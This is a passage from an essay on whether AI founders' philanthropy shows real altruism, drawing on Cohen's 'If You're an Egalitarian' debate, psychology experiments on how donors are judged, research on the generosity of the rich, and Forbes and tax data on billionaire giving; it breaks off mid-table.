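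How a founder gives, such as paying for independent evaluations and ending funding for projects that fail, is at best indirect evidence of good judgement. Another forum commenter wanted effective altruists to be stricter about their reasoning than about their money, because better thinking probably makes more difference than extreme material sacrifice. That priority seems right for people who run AI companies.

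### Keeping the money to do more good

Founders who have given little may say they can do more good by building the company or reinvesting than by giving now, and some of them may be right. A $10 billion fortune that grows by 15% a year becomes about $40 billion in ten years, which will help more people unless good opportunities to give become much scarcer.

The calculation changes if the founder might never give. Suppose the founder has a 5% chance each year of permanently losing interest in giving. After ten years, there is about a 60% chance that they still want to give, so the expected gift is $24 billion. If the fortune grows by only 5% a year, it reaches $16 billion and the expected gift is slightly below the original $10 billion.

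As One for the World and Giving What We Can point out, a donor who wants to wait can put the money in an irreversible vehicle such as a donor-advised fund, where it can stay invested. A founder who does this gets most of the growth without the risk of later deciding to keep the money. The potential for growth is therefore a good reason to delay grants, but a much weaker reason to delay the transfer into the fund.

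A founder can also give away most of their shares and keep building the company, because donating existing shares takes no money out of the business. With a share structure like Anthropic's, the founder need not lose control either. Founders have a better case for keeping their wealth if they need the cash to start another useful venture, and outsiders can check later whether they started one.

### Cohen's question

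Political philosophers have argued over a similar defence, made by rich people who believe in equality. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich*, G. A. Cohen (2000) asked whether such people can consistently keep their money. Cohen grew up in a working-class communist home and became a relatively well-paid professor, and he admitted that he gave away only a small fraction of his earnings. He recalled hearing Harold Lever, a millionaire British Labour politician, on a phone-in show when the party was close to insolvency. A caller asked why Lever didn't pay off the party's debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever and the host treated the question as ridiculous.

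Cohen considers a person who seems to believe in equality, to be rich because they give little away, and to think their behaviour is consistent with their principles. In the lecture version, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, he says he doesn't doubt that such people believe in equality. People often fail to do what they think is right, and a rich egalitarian who admits to this may have a decent excuse. Cohen is interested in those who think they are justified in keeping the money.

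Whether wealthy people who favour equality are obliged to give their money away depends largely on why they favour it. Someone who merely thinks an equal society would be better needn't feel obliged to bring it about, because most philosophers reject a general duty to make the world as good as possible. Someone who thinks inequality is unjust will find it harder to justify keeping their wealth, since they are keeping the proceeds of an injustice and could give them to its victims. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, compares this to finding a neighbour's wallet, which the finder should return without waiting for the police to insist.

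A common defence of not giving more is that one person's donations are too small to matter. Cohen answers that a rich person can make a huge difference to many people, and that most rich egalitarians already give smaller amounts, which by the same reasoning would matter even less. The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered the subtler defence that people could reasonably accept a high tax yet refuse to give the same amount voluntarily, partly because deciding to give puts such a strain on the will.

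Cohen replied that a donor need only decide once, by signing a standing order at the bank. He imagined a soldier who must lose a foot to save a comrade. Cutting it off himself would be much worse than having someone else do it, but if a machine did the cutting, having to press the button would add little to the hardship. Similarly, a donor loses the same amount of money whoever orders the payment. According to Paul (2023), in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, Nagel later said that he had no answer to Cohen and that his own reasons for not giving "all strike me as rationalizations".

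Cohen had more sympathy for some other defences. Parents who give when their rich friends don't may have to refuse their child a bicycle like the ones the friends' children get. People used to wealth may feel constantly deprived without it. And some rich egalitarians may do more for equality by keeping their money, because it gives them access to powerful people.

Cohen reached no verdict. Pleasants (2023), in *If You’re an Egalitarian … So What?*, criticises the later philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman for attributing to Cohen their own conclusion that egalitarians should not be so rich. MacLeod (2012), in *If You’re a Libertarian, How Come You’re So Rich?*, thinks the answer depends on how closely people must live by their principles. Pleasants also warns that people who don't believe in equality often ask Cohen's question to discredit that belief. Critics of technology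 founders can make the same mistake if they treat a founder's hypocrisy about altruism as an argument against altruism.

Most founders don't claim to be egalitarians. They say they want to benefit humanity, and they can want that while believing they came by their fortunes fairly. If they do believe it, the comparison with the wallet fails, and so does Cohen's most serious charge. By his own reasoning, a founder who thinks helping people is good but not a duty can keep the money without being inconsistent.

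This protection weakens as founders claim more. Amodei has written that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve inequality, and someone who accepts that obligation can no longer say that giving is merely good. Effective altruism can be just as demanding. Peter Singer, in the World Economic Forum's *Why does extreme altruism make people feel uncomfortable?* (2016), asks whether we must keep giving until we are almost as poor as the people we help. He describes how Julia Wise felt as a child that, if everyone is equally valuable, she should give away her ice-cream money whenever someone else would benefit more from it. Her reasoning doesn't depend on who deserves to own what, but a founder who accepts it will find keeping a fortune as hard to justify as Cohen's egalitarians do.

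Most of Cohen's replies also apply to founders, and they are stronger against larger fortunes. Saying that a donation would be a drop in the ocean is a poor excuse for a billionaire who wants to help people, even if it might be a reasonable one for someone who wants to make society equal. A founder could give the money away with one signature, so giving would not put a lasting strain on the will. And a family that keeps 20% of $14 billion still has $2.8 billion, so it would not have to go without ordinary things such as bicycles.

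The strongest defence of founders who keep their fortunes is that they need the money for their cause. Paul thinks this is the only defence that might clear a rich egalitarian of hypocrisy, and tests it on the investor George Soros, who has spent decades promoting egalitarian reforms. According to Paul, Soros joined other billionaires in calling for the US to keep its estate tax, while arranging for his own fortune to pass to his heirs through a trust that avoids the tax. Paul is a critic of egalitarianism, but his test is fair. For an AI founder who keeps a fortune to make AI safe, the test would be whether they also accept the rules they recommend for others.

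Cohen's separation of belief from behaviour also limits what we can infer from a small gift, because a founder who gives little may sincerely want to help humanity but want other things more. Cohen opens his lecture with a passage by George Eliot about a man whose "desires had been stronger than his theoretic beliefs" and who gradually explained away the difference.

### Would billionaires share the wealth that AI creates?

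The strength of those other wants would matter far more if AI made its owners vastly richer. *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, argues that if engineers learn to make AI do what its controllers want, nearly all of its output will serve those controllers. Its evidence is that the median American gives nothing to fight global poverty, and it says this is true even of Americans who earn a thousand times as much as Nigerians.

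One commenter objected that a reasonable fraction of extremely wealthy people have committed much of their money to charity. The commenter added that even if they did so mainly for their reputations, similar pressures might do some good in future. Matthew Barnett replied that the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6% of their combined net worth, according to Forbes. Barnett thought this suggested that billionaires, like most people, are mostly selfish and don't become much less so as they grow richer. The first commenter accepted the figure but thought it supported an initial guess that the rich would share about 10%, far more than 0.1%. Overall, the commenter was more optimistic than that guess.

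The two largely agree about the data. Barnett was asking about character, and 6% is very little for people who could give away 90% and still live comfortably. The other commenter was asking how much would reach everyone else. If AI multiplied the world's output by 100, a tenth of it would be ten times what the world produces today. Everyone might then be well off even if the owners were selfish, as long as they wanted nothing worse than luxury. A commenter in a separate discussion doubted this, because powerful people also have an urge to dominate others.

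Neither 6% nor 10% is a good forecast, because both come from fortunes that are tiny compared with the ones in question, and an average over 400 people is weak evidence about the few who might control advanced AI. Some participants thought that people would have no reason to be selfish at that scale, and one asked what difference it would make to a Californian to own tens of thousands of stars instead of two or three. Another replied that AI companies and their investors could already commit all their profits to the public, and had not done so.

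That answer is stronger evidence than the Forbes figure, because it concerns the industry that would have to share. Since then, Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their own shares. But *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable. The pledge also doesn't cover other investors' shares.

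The 6% figure might seem too low because many billionaires who have given little so far plan to leave most of their wealth to charity. Barnett gave them little credit for this because people have no selfish use for money after they die, except perhaps to fund a trust if their bodies have been frozen in the hope of revival. A selfish person loses almost nothing by promising a charitable bequest and gains admiration now, so they may promise one nearly as readily as an altruist would.

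A charitable bequest is slightly better evidence of commitment when the donor has heirs, because a billionaire who leaves money to strangers instead of their children has given up something they may care about. But a large enough fortune can make the children rich and still leave billions for charity.

Bequests are an especially poor guide to how people would share wealth from AI. Most of today's billionaires expect to die within a few decades, can't buy much more time, and have to leave their fortunes to someone else. If AI let the rich live far longer, they would have a selfish use for that money.

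## Experiments on how people judge donors

People judge a donor more by the size of the gift than by the good it does. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, tested this with short stories about ordinary donors. In one, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a charity, which uses the money to cure blindness in either one Ethiopian child or ten. Altogether, 533 Americans each read one version of a story and rated the gift's praiseworthiness and the donor's character on scales from 0 to 10.

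Each tenfold increase in the gift added 0.40 points to praise and 0.45 to character. Helping ten times as many people added only 0.16 and 0.04, neither of which could be distinguished from zero. The effect of gift size was also modest, since a donor who gave a hundred times as much gained less than one point out of ten.

Johnson proposes that people praise acts that reveal good character. Donors control how much they give, but what the money achieves depends partly on the charity and on luck. If this is right, the size of a gift should matter less when observers already know the donor's character. In a second study, 509 participants read the same stories with an added description of the donor, such as a receptionist who earns about $31,000 and gives away about 30% of it every year. The effect of a tenfold larger gift on character ratings fell to 0.07, which is not significantly different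 from zero, and its effect on praise fell to 0.25. The drop for character is statistically significant, but the drop for praise could be due to chance because the margins of error overlap widely.

A founder with a long record of giving may therefore gain little from one more donation, while a first large gift could do a lot for the reputation of a founder with no record. But participants in the first study didn't know the donors' incomes, so they could judge the sacrifice only by the dollar amount. A billion dollars sounds like an enormous sacrifice even when the donor lives just as comfortably without it, and Johnson's results don't show how well people correct for that.

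### Time and money

People give more moral credit for volunteering than for donating money. Johnson and Park (2021), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, asked 200 Americans to compare two women who each earn about $70,000 a year. One spends a week building houses in Nepal, and the other gives a week's pay to a charity that hires Nepali carpenters. Participants thought the money did slightly more good, but they found the volunteer more praiseworthy. The difference in praiseworthiness was 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which falls between what psychologists usually call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

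A second study of 230 people matched the two gifts more carefully. One donor gave 40 hours of time and the other gave the equivalent in pay, based on the price each participant put on their own time. Both gifts saved ten animals. Participants still rated the volunteer higher on praise (d = 0.72) and character (d = 0.63). They also thought volunteering was a much greater sacrifice (d = 1.27), apparently because they see time as more a part of a person than money is. When both donors worked an extra weekend shift, one as a volunteer and the other for pay that she then donated, the difference in praise was no longer significant.

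Donors of money can narrow the gap in praise between themselves and volunteers by describing their gifts as working time. In one study, 175 people judged a story in which one woman volunteered for 10 hours and another, who earned $20 an hour, gave $200. The volunteer led on praise by 1.31 points on a scale from −5 to 5. When the story described the $200 as 10 hours' worth of income, her lead fell to 0.86. According to the paper's abstract, this kind of reframing "reduced and even reversed" the preference for time, but here it removed only about a third of the gap.

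The same reframing would probably hurt founders. Someone who became worth $20 billion in five years of 60-hour weeks gained about $1.3 million an hour, so a $10 million gift equals about one day's work. Johnson and Park suggest that people who give away a windfall may also get less credit than people who worked for the money, though they didn't test this. They did find that people who gave money seemed slightly more powerful (d = 0.15) and sophisticated (d = 0.22) than volunteers, even though they seemed less moral.

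### Public and anonymous gifts

Observers suspect public donors of showing off, but also think they want to encourage others. Chapman, Valenzuela and Vohs (2024), in *More than just your name*, asked 313 Americans about someone who gave $10 or $100 to a struggling restaurant, either anonymously or under their real name. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the wish to show off or impress people at 3.62 for public donors and 1.55 for anonymous ones. They rated the wish to encourage other donors at 4.82 for public donors and 4.19 for anonymous ones. Publicity accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of showing off, but only 4% in ratings of encouragement. Participants rated both motives higher for the $100 gift than for the $10 gift.

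Chapman and colleagues count encouraging others as an altruistic motive, though vain donors can claim it too. Their results also depended on which questions they asked. In a later study of 281 students, they replaced the question about showing off with broader ones about self-interest, and the gap shrank, with scores of 3.27 and 2.71. These students thought public and anonymous donors were equally kind, trustworthy and concerned for the people they were helping. However, at most half of those who had seen a donation remembered it, which may have weakened the results.

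A short message can change how people interpret a public gift. In another study, 350 participants saw a donation page that told donors either that displaying their name could show their generosity or that it could motivate others. Participants rated public donors' desire to inspire others at 4.40 after the first message and 5.24 after the second. A founder who presents a pledge as an example to other billionaires may therefore make a better impression, whatever the real motive.

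Giving more may not make up for giving publicly. In one experiment in *Maimonides' Ladder*, even a gift a hundred times larger did not offset participants' disapproval of a donor who revealed their identity. In another, participants acting as observers disapproved of donations they would have preferred as recipients.

Chapman and colleagues describe experiments by Berman and colleagues (2015) in which donors who mentioned a gift seemed more altruistic if the listener hadn't known about it, and less altruistic if the listener already knew. Newspapers report most founders' large gifts, so founders probably have little to gain by mentioning them.

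### Gifts that also benefit the giver

People sometimes think worse of someone who does good for selfish reasons than of someone who is simply selfish. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) gives the example of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, there was an outcry and the company soon collapsed. Donations from one annual event fell from $71 million to $11 million.

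In their first experiment, participants read about a man who volunteers many hours a week at either a homeless shelter or a coffee shop to win the affection of a woman who works there. In another, they read about Frank Mulberry, the owner of a large chain of department stores, who tries to attract customers by spending millions on either charity or advertising. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Mulberry experiment with 501 people chosen to resemble the US population, using an analysis registered in advance. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) repeated the shelter experiment and added stories about a resort owner who cleans up a beach to attract tourists.

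The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 9, where higher is more favourable. The participant counts include groups who read other versions of the stories.

| Source | Participants | Comparison | Good deed for selfish reasons | Purely selfish act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and Cain | 162 | Shelter or coffee shop | 4.75 | 5.62 |
| Newman and Cain | 145 | Charity or advertising | 5.70 | 6.34 |
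| Alcala and colleagues | 501 | Charity or advertising | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| Hafenbrädl | 798 | Shelter or coffee shop | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| Hafenbrädl | 601 | Cleaning a beach or renovating a resort | 6.53 | 7.15 |
| Hafenbrädl | 215 | Cleaning a beach or building a private road | 6.68 | 6.09 |

Participants rated the self-interested good deed below the selfish act in five of the six comparisons. The gap was largest in the replication by Alcala and colleagues (d = 0.84), which also had the donor most like a technology founder. In the other comparison, the selfish act was building a road that helped only the resort and its guests. The good deed scored lower there only after Hafenbrädl adjusted for how beneficial participants thought each act was.

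This distaste can cost charities money. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine running either a charity or a company, then choose between a fundraiser who took a percentage and one who charged a small flat fee but might raise less. On average, those who imagined running a charity would give up about $173,000 to avoid the first fundraiser, compared with $59,000 for those who imagined running a company.

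Newman and Cain think the penalty arises because people compare a self-interested donor with a selfless one, but don't compare an advertiser with a donor. In support of this, Alcala and colleagues found that Mulberry's rating as a donor rose from 5.28 to 6.56 when they pointed out that he could have spent the money on advertising instead. His rating as an advertiser fell from 6.76 to 5.58 when they pointed out that he could have given his advertising money to charity. People will likewise judge a founder who gives for publicity more favorably when they compare that founder with one who gives nothing than with a selfless donor.

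Hafenbrädl's deeper explanation is that people reserve praise and trust for those who make a sacrifice, so a donor who seems to claim these rewards without making one looks like a cheat. If so, the penalty should disappear when the donor claims no credit, and in the shelter experiment it did. When the man told the woman at the start that he was volunteering only because he wanted to date her, his ratings were 5.07 at the shelter and 5.09 at the coffee shop. The resort owner also scored higher when hardly anyone knew about the beach cleaning (6.98) than when he advertised it (6.53), even though he made the same profit.

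Founders might therefore lose less trust by admitting that their giving also helps the company or reduces their taxes. Giving up an obvious reward may not remove suspicion, since Sam Altman has said that holding no equity in OpenAI made people trust him less. The experiments can't show how often founders face this penalty, because participants read the selfish motive outright in nearly all these stories, whereas people have to guess the motives of real founders.

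### Hypocrisy and taking one's own advice

Hafenbrädl drew on research by Jordan and colleagues (2017), who found that people punish wrongdoers more harshly for wrongs the wrongdoers have condemned in others. Jordan and colleagues explain this as a reaction to false signalling. Condemning a wrong implies that the speaker doesn't commit it, so hypocrites gain a good reputation by deception. Hypocrites who admitted to the wrong they condemned largely escaped the extra punishment, although their behaviour was just as inconsistent with their words.

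On this account, a founder who urges other rich people to give, and admits to having given too little, is likely to be judged less harshly than one who lets the public assume they have given enough. A founder who describes a revocable pledge as money already given risks harsher judgment, because people who later learn that the money has not been given may feel deceived, even if the founder still intends to pay.

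People who take their own advice are also more persuasive. Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign to install solar panels in 58 US towns. Local organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more residents than organisers who hadn't. The organisers with panels may have been keener or better at selling, so the researchers also ran three randomised survey experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants responded better to organisers who had installed panels, largely because they thought these organisers really believed in the panels.

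By the same logic, billionaires who have given away most of their wealth should be better at persuading others to do the same. Their giving shows that they believe in giving, so it is weaker support for what they say about AI safety. To gain the same credibility on safety, they would have to follow their own safety advice when it hurt their companies.

### From ordinary donors to billionaires

Few experiments, even recent ones, have made the donor a billionaire. The closest work concerns rich people in general. In a passage quoted by the Capital Research Center, Black and Davidai report that people consider rich donors more moral and so assume that they earned their fortunes through hard work. In Columbia Business School's *Do Wealthy People Deserve to Be Rich?*, Davidai said that frugality has a similar effect, and that thinking the rich deserve their wealth affects how much people want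 to tax them.

A gift is very weak evidence of how the donor made the money, since people can give away an inheritance or the profits of a fraud. If observers treat it as good evidence, they may also assume that a generous founder runs a company responsibly. Given Black and Davidai's finding, even a selfish billionaire has a reason to donate if doing so weakens support for higher taxes.

Billionaires may have to give more than other people to make a good impression. In The Harris Poll's *Americans and Billionaires Survey* (2024), 71% of Americans said billionaires weren't doing enough with their fortunes to improve society. The survey measured opinion about billionaires as a group, so it can't show how people would react to a particular gift.

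The reasons founders give for their donations may also affect how people judge them. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) used seven studies with 1,690 participants to compare hypothetical donors who made identical gifts out of either justice or generosity. How people saw these donors depended on whether the donors stated their own motives. Dario Amodei's talk of an obligation sounds more like justice than generosity, and might make a different impression from that of a founder who wants to be kind.

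Applying any of these results to founders is risky. Most of the gifts were between $5 and a few thousand dollars, and participants usually read about a single act by a stranger. The public has seen many founders make promises, run companies and answer critics for years. Johnson's second study suggests that people rely less on any one gift when they know more about the donor.

These experiments also measure what people think of donors without testing whether those opinions are right. Observers may be wrong to think that anonymous donors are kinder, or that volunteers are more committed than people who give money. To test these judgements, researchers would have to record what observers infer from a gift and then check how the donor behaves later, when generosity requires sacrifice or nobody is watching.

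## Experiments on whether the rich are less generous

Rich people seem to be about as generous as everyone else, perhaps slightly more. A group of psychologists reported the opposite in 2010, and the press eagerly took up the idea, but larger studies have mostly contradicted it. If wealth made people selfish, or if selfish people were more likely to become wealthy, an observer should start with a lower estimate of any founder's altruism.

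### Four experiments and eight surveys

The dispute began when *Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus, Côté and colleagues, 2010) argued that people of lower social class have less money and less control over their lives, so they learn to rely on one another and pay more attention to other people's needs. Social class here usually means a mix of income, education and job prestige, though some studies ask people to rank themselves.

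Piff and colleagues ran four experiments, each with roughly 80 to 155 people. The first used a dictator game, in which one player receives something of value and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. Lower-class players gave more. In the other experiments, lower-class participants favoured giving a larger share of a salary to charity, entrusted more to a stranger in an economic game, and gave up more time to help a lab partner who had arrived late.

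Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, found nearly the reverse in eight studies using large surveys from Germany, the US and other countries, some with more than 30,000 respondents. Higher-class people were more likely to donate to charity, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and helped more in everyday situations. In a trust game with 1,421 players, they were more trusting and more trustworthy. The size of the effect varied by country and behaviour, but it never ran in the direction that Piff and colleagues had reported.

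The finding about percentages conflicts with a familiar claim that the poor give away a larger share of their income than the rich. That claim usually comes from looking only at people who donate. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), in *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, cite US figures in which donors with incomes below $15,000 gave 3.6% of their income and those above $200,000 gave 1.8%. But only 30% of the poorer households gave anything, compared with 91% of the richer ones, so the poorer group as a whole gave about 1.1% of its income and the richer group about 1.6%.

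Small samples are one likely reason for the conflict. Piff and other colleagues later ran seven experiments, and in each one higher-class people behaved less ethically. Korndörfer and colleagues report that a critic named Francis calculated only about a 2% chance that all seven experiments would succeed with samples of that size, even if the effects were real. Francis suspected that unsuccessful results had gone unpublished.

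Stamos, Lange and colleagues (2020), in *Having less, giving more?*, then tried to repeat the 2010 findings in two studies with plans registered in advance. According to FORRT's *Having less, giving more*, an entry in a database of replications, one study closely copied the dictator game with Californian university students, and both were large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effect, but neither found it. *Are poor people actually more generous*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, cautiously concluded that there was no good evidence that wealthy people are more selfish, and that researchers needed better measures of both wealth and altruism before they could say much more.

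### Misdelivered letters in a Dutch city

Surveys and student experiments include few very rich people. In one of the US surveys behind the claim about percentages, the top income group averaged about $158,000 a year, a comfortable salary but far short of a founder's fortune.

Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) had Dutch millionaires play a dictator game with real recipients. Andreoni and colleagues note that the millionaires gave more to non-millionaires than to fellow millionaires. This suggests that they cared who needed the money and weren't just sharing out of habit. But people who join an experiment know that researchers are watching, and millionaires who agree to take part may be kinder than those who refuse. A sum that matters to a poor recipient may also be too small for a millionaire to miss.

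In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided the first two problems by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They picked 180 households on a Dutch city's most expensive streets and 180 in its cheapest social housing. Official records later showed average wealth of about €2.5 million in the first group and €27,000 in the second.

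Over ten weeks in late 2013, the experimenters put on postal uniforms and delivered a letter meant for someone else to each of these homes. Through the thin envelope, the household could read a note from a grandfather to his grandson Joost and see that he had enclosed €5 or €20. Half the envelopes held a banknote, and the rest held a bank transfer card that only Joost could use, so a household gained nothing by keeping the card. Forwarding the letter meant dropping it in a public mailbox, which people in a separate survey thought would take about three minutes.

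The rich households forwarded 81% of the letters and the poor households 38%. The table shows the breakdown and includes a further test in which other households could earn €20 for themselves by posting an envelope to a university.

| What the household had to post | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
|---|---|---|
| A banknote for Joost | 77% | 28% |
| A transfer card for Joost | 86% | 48% |
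| An envelope that earned the household €20 | 69% | 60% |

The transfer cards helped to separate generosity from need, because poor households had no reason to be tempted by them. Poor households returned cards at a rate 20 percentage points higher than banknotes. For rich households the difference was 9 points, which could be due to chance. Even with the cards, the return rate was 38 points higher among rich households than among poor ones.

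Money worries explained some of the remaining gap. Poor households became less likely to forward a letter with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After adjusting for this and for the distance to the nearest mailbox, the gap for cards was 31 points. Andreoni and colleagues say they can't identify its cause from their data, and that it might be wealth, education or social standing.

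In a 2017 working paper, Andreoni and colleagues used a model to estimate how altruistic the rich and the poor would be without financial pressure. In the model, a household forwards a transfer card if α − p(w + 1) > 0, where α is the household's wish to help, w is the number of weeks since the week of payday, and p is the pressure that each week adds. For a banknote, the condition is α − n − p(w + 1) > 0, where n is the benefit of keeping the cash, less any guilt. The estimates of α were 0.776 for the rich and 0.850 for the poor, which implies that without pressure the rich would forward about 78% of the cards and the poor about 80%. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the two groups have equally good intentions and that the poor simply have less money.

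That conclusion depends heavily on the model. The figure for the poor comes from extending their trend back to a point of no pressure, which nobody observed. The figure for the rich is lowered by a slight rise in their return rate as more time passed since payday, which the model treats as a real effect. Without that rise, the estimated share forwarded by the rich would be 86%. The margin of error is wide enough to cover that difference and much larger ones in either direction, so the result is consistent with equal altruism but falls far short of proving it.

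It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was altruism. Households were no more likely to forward €20 than €5, although Joost stood to lose four times as much. The working paper takes this as a sign that concern for his welfare did not motivate the decision. People who feel obliged to pass on other people's post would behave the same way. Still, rich households posted more letters for Joost than they did to earn €20 for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the rich care only about themselves.

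### The combined evidence

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, measured by how much they helped others or intended to, with a pooled correlation of 0.065. If class and prosociality both follow a bell curve, someone from the higher-class half of the population has about a 52% chance of being in the more prosocial half.

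An experimenter would need about 1,850 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The 2010 experiments each had fewer than 160 people, so they could not have detected it reliably in either direction. The envelope experiment found an unusually large effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. Comparing only the very rich with the very poor exaggerates a correlation, but probably not by enough to explain a figure that high. Because the envelope experiment is a single study in one city, it should not count for much against hundreds of weaker results.

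Even the small positive link may partly reflect how researchers measured behaviour. The *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* separates behaviour that researchers observed from behaviour that participants or others reported. The correlation with social class was 0.104 for reported behaviour and 0.016 for observed behaviour, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Richer people exaggerating their good deeds more may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because parents, teachers and colleagues described higher-class people about as favourably as those people described themselves. Laboratory games may also miss ways that richer people help in daily life, such as giving to charities.

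The link was also stronger in public (0.065) than in private (0.016), so an audience may matter more to richer people. This is only weak evidence that founders give for show, since the public and private studies may have differed in other ways, and the envelope experiment, where the rich did best of all, was private.

Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, think both sides of the dispute are partly right. On their account, lower-class people feel more connected to others and so are more ready to help someone they meet, but they can't afford to give as much money. To test this, they sorted the studies of actual behaviour in Wu and colleagues' data by whether helping cost money and whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. The correlation between class and helping was 0.12 when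 helping cost money and involved no contact, as with most donations, but about 0.02 when the helper dealt with the person directly, whether or not helping cost money.

The first half of this account has weaker support than the second. If lower-class people were more willing to help face to face, the correlation should turn negative when helping is free, and it didn't. Stark and colleagues reply that even free help usually requires something else, such as time. They also looked for the feeling of connection in a German survey, but measured it by how strongly people disagreed that the course of their life depended on themselves, and someone might disagree because they feel powerless.

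Richer people compare better with poorer people in donating to charity than in other kinds of helping, probably because they can afford to give more. A founder's donations will therefore look impressive beside an ordinary person's even if the two are equally altruistic.

Some researchers have suggested that the rich become less generous where inequality is high. If true, this would count against American founders. It might also explain a pattern that *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* (2019) describes, in which US experiments had tended to find the rich less generous while European ones had not. In one European dictator game, for instance, doctors gave more than nurses. But Wu and colleagues found that the overall link between class and prosocial behaviour did not differ significantly between more and less equal societies, and Korndörfer and colleagues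 found no negative effect of higher class in the American surveys they analysed.

### From millionaires to founders

None of these samples includes founders worth billions. The rich Dutch households had about 90 times the wealth of the poor ones, while a founder with $20 billion has roughly 8,000 times the wealth of those rich households, equivalent to a 90-fold increase applied twice. If the pooled correlation held all the way up, a founder five standard deviations above average in social class would be only a third of a standard deviation more prosocial than average. The data don't show that the correlation holds that far.

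Founders also differ from other rich people. In the envelope experiment, the adults in rich households were 56 years old on average, and 43% of those households included someone drawing a pension. They lived in one of the world's least corrupt countries, and some may have inherited their money. Unlike owning an expensive house, starting a company and keeping control of it for years may select for ambition or for willingness to ignore other people's objections. Andreoni and colleagues call for research on how wealthy people got their money.

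The small stakes are a further problem. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, €20 was about 0.0008% of the average rich household's wealth. The same fraction of $20 billion is $160,000, a sum a founder could give up without noticing. As in Spence's model, an act this cheap can't separate the altruistic from the selfish. The experiment might also make some rich people look less generous than they are, if they ignore trivial requests but think hard about large gifts. Someone who finds a stranger's letter also doesn't have to weigh control of a company, a place on a list of billionaires or what their children will inherit.

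The studies therefore give little reason to think a founder is selfish just for being rich. But they also don't support a founder's claim to work for the good of humanity, which implies far more altruism than average. At best they show that rich people are about as altruistic as the average person, and in the US figures even households with incomes above $200,000 gave away less than 2% of what they earned.

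## What financial records show about giving by the very rich

The richest Americans give away a larger share of their income than other people do, but so small a share of their wealth that their fortunes grow much faster than they give money away. A few donors account for most of what the group has given. Several of the people with the largest technology fortunes have made almost no recorded gifts.

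Forbes ranks the 400 richest Americans each year and estimates how much each has given to charity so far. In 2025 they had given a total of $319 billion and were worth $6.6 trillion, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, a reprint of the Forbes article. Their giving share, which is lifetime gifts divided by the sum of those gifts and current wealth, was 4.6%. It was 5% in 2024 and under 6% in 2023, the year of the figure that Matthew Barnett cited on LessWrong.

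The share fell because wealth grew quickly. In the year to 2025, recorded gifts rose by $32 billion and wealth by $1.2 trillion, so the 400 gave away less than 3 cents for every dollar they gained. According to *Forbes* (2026), a report on the new list by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, they were worth $8 trillion by September 2026, and 20 people held half of it. To keep the giving share at 4.6%, the 400 would have had to give about $67 billion that year, twice as much as the year before.

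Most people on the list have given less than 4.6%. In 2025, 40% of them had given less than 1%, and 74% less than 5%. Only eleven had given 20% or more, which earns the top score of 5 on Forbes's scale. TBS's *America's most generous givers* shows that the country's 25 biggest donors had given $275 billion by the end of 2025. This total and the one for the full list differ slightly in date and membership, but they suggest that about 25 people gave more than four-fifths of the money.

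Most of those donors are not among the very richest people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that 17 of the 25 had given away more than 10% of their wealth, but that Warren Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have done so. This is partly because people who give a lot away fall in the ranking. But someone who gives away 10% of a fortune keeps 90% of it, so this effect is too small to explain why the other eleven had given no more than that.

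Americans gave a record $617 billion in 2025, according to the Giving USA report summarised in Fore's *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ Americans gave a record*. Living individuals gave $394 billion of this and foundations gave $117 billion. The $32 billion that Forbes added to its count of giving by the 400 equals about 6% of those two amounts combined, though the periods don't match exactly.

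The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade newspaper, ranks each year's 50 largest American donors. Its *Philanthropy 50 2026* (2026) puts Michael Bloomberg first for 2025, with $4.3 billion, and Bill Gates second, with $3.7 billion. Only 19 of the 50 were also on the Forbes 400, which surprised one of the scholars who discussed the list in Fortune (2026). Another Fortune article (2026) reported that MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, gave about $7 billion that year. The ranking must therefore leave out most or all of the gifts of the year's largest donor.

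### Income or wealth

Tax returns are a better source than press estimates because people risk a penalty if they exaggerate their gifts on a return. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) used names, birth dates and home states to match 98% of the Forbes 400 to their returns. It then studied the richest 0.0002% of US households, about 367 in 2018–20. The average household in this group was worth $8 billion and gave about $52 million a year.

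That $52 million looks very generous or rather stingy depending on what it is divided by.

| Divided by | Average for the group | Gifts as a share | Same share for all Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on the tax return | $189 million | 27% | – |
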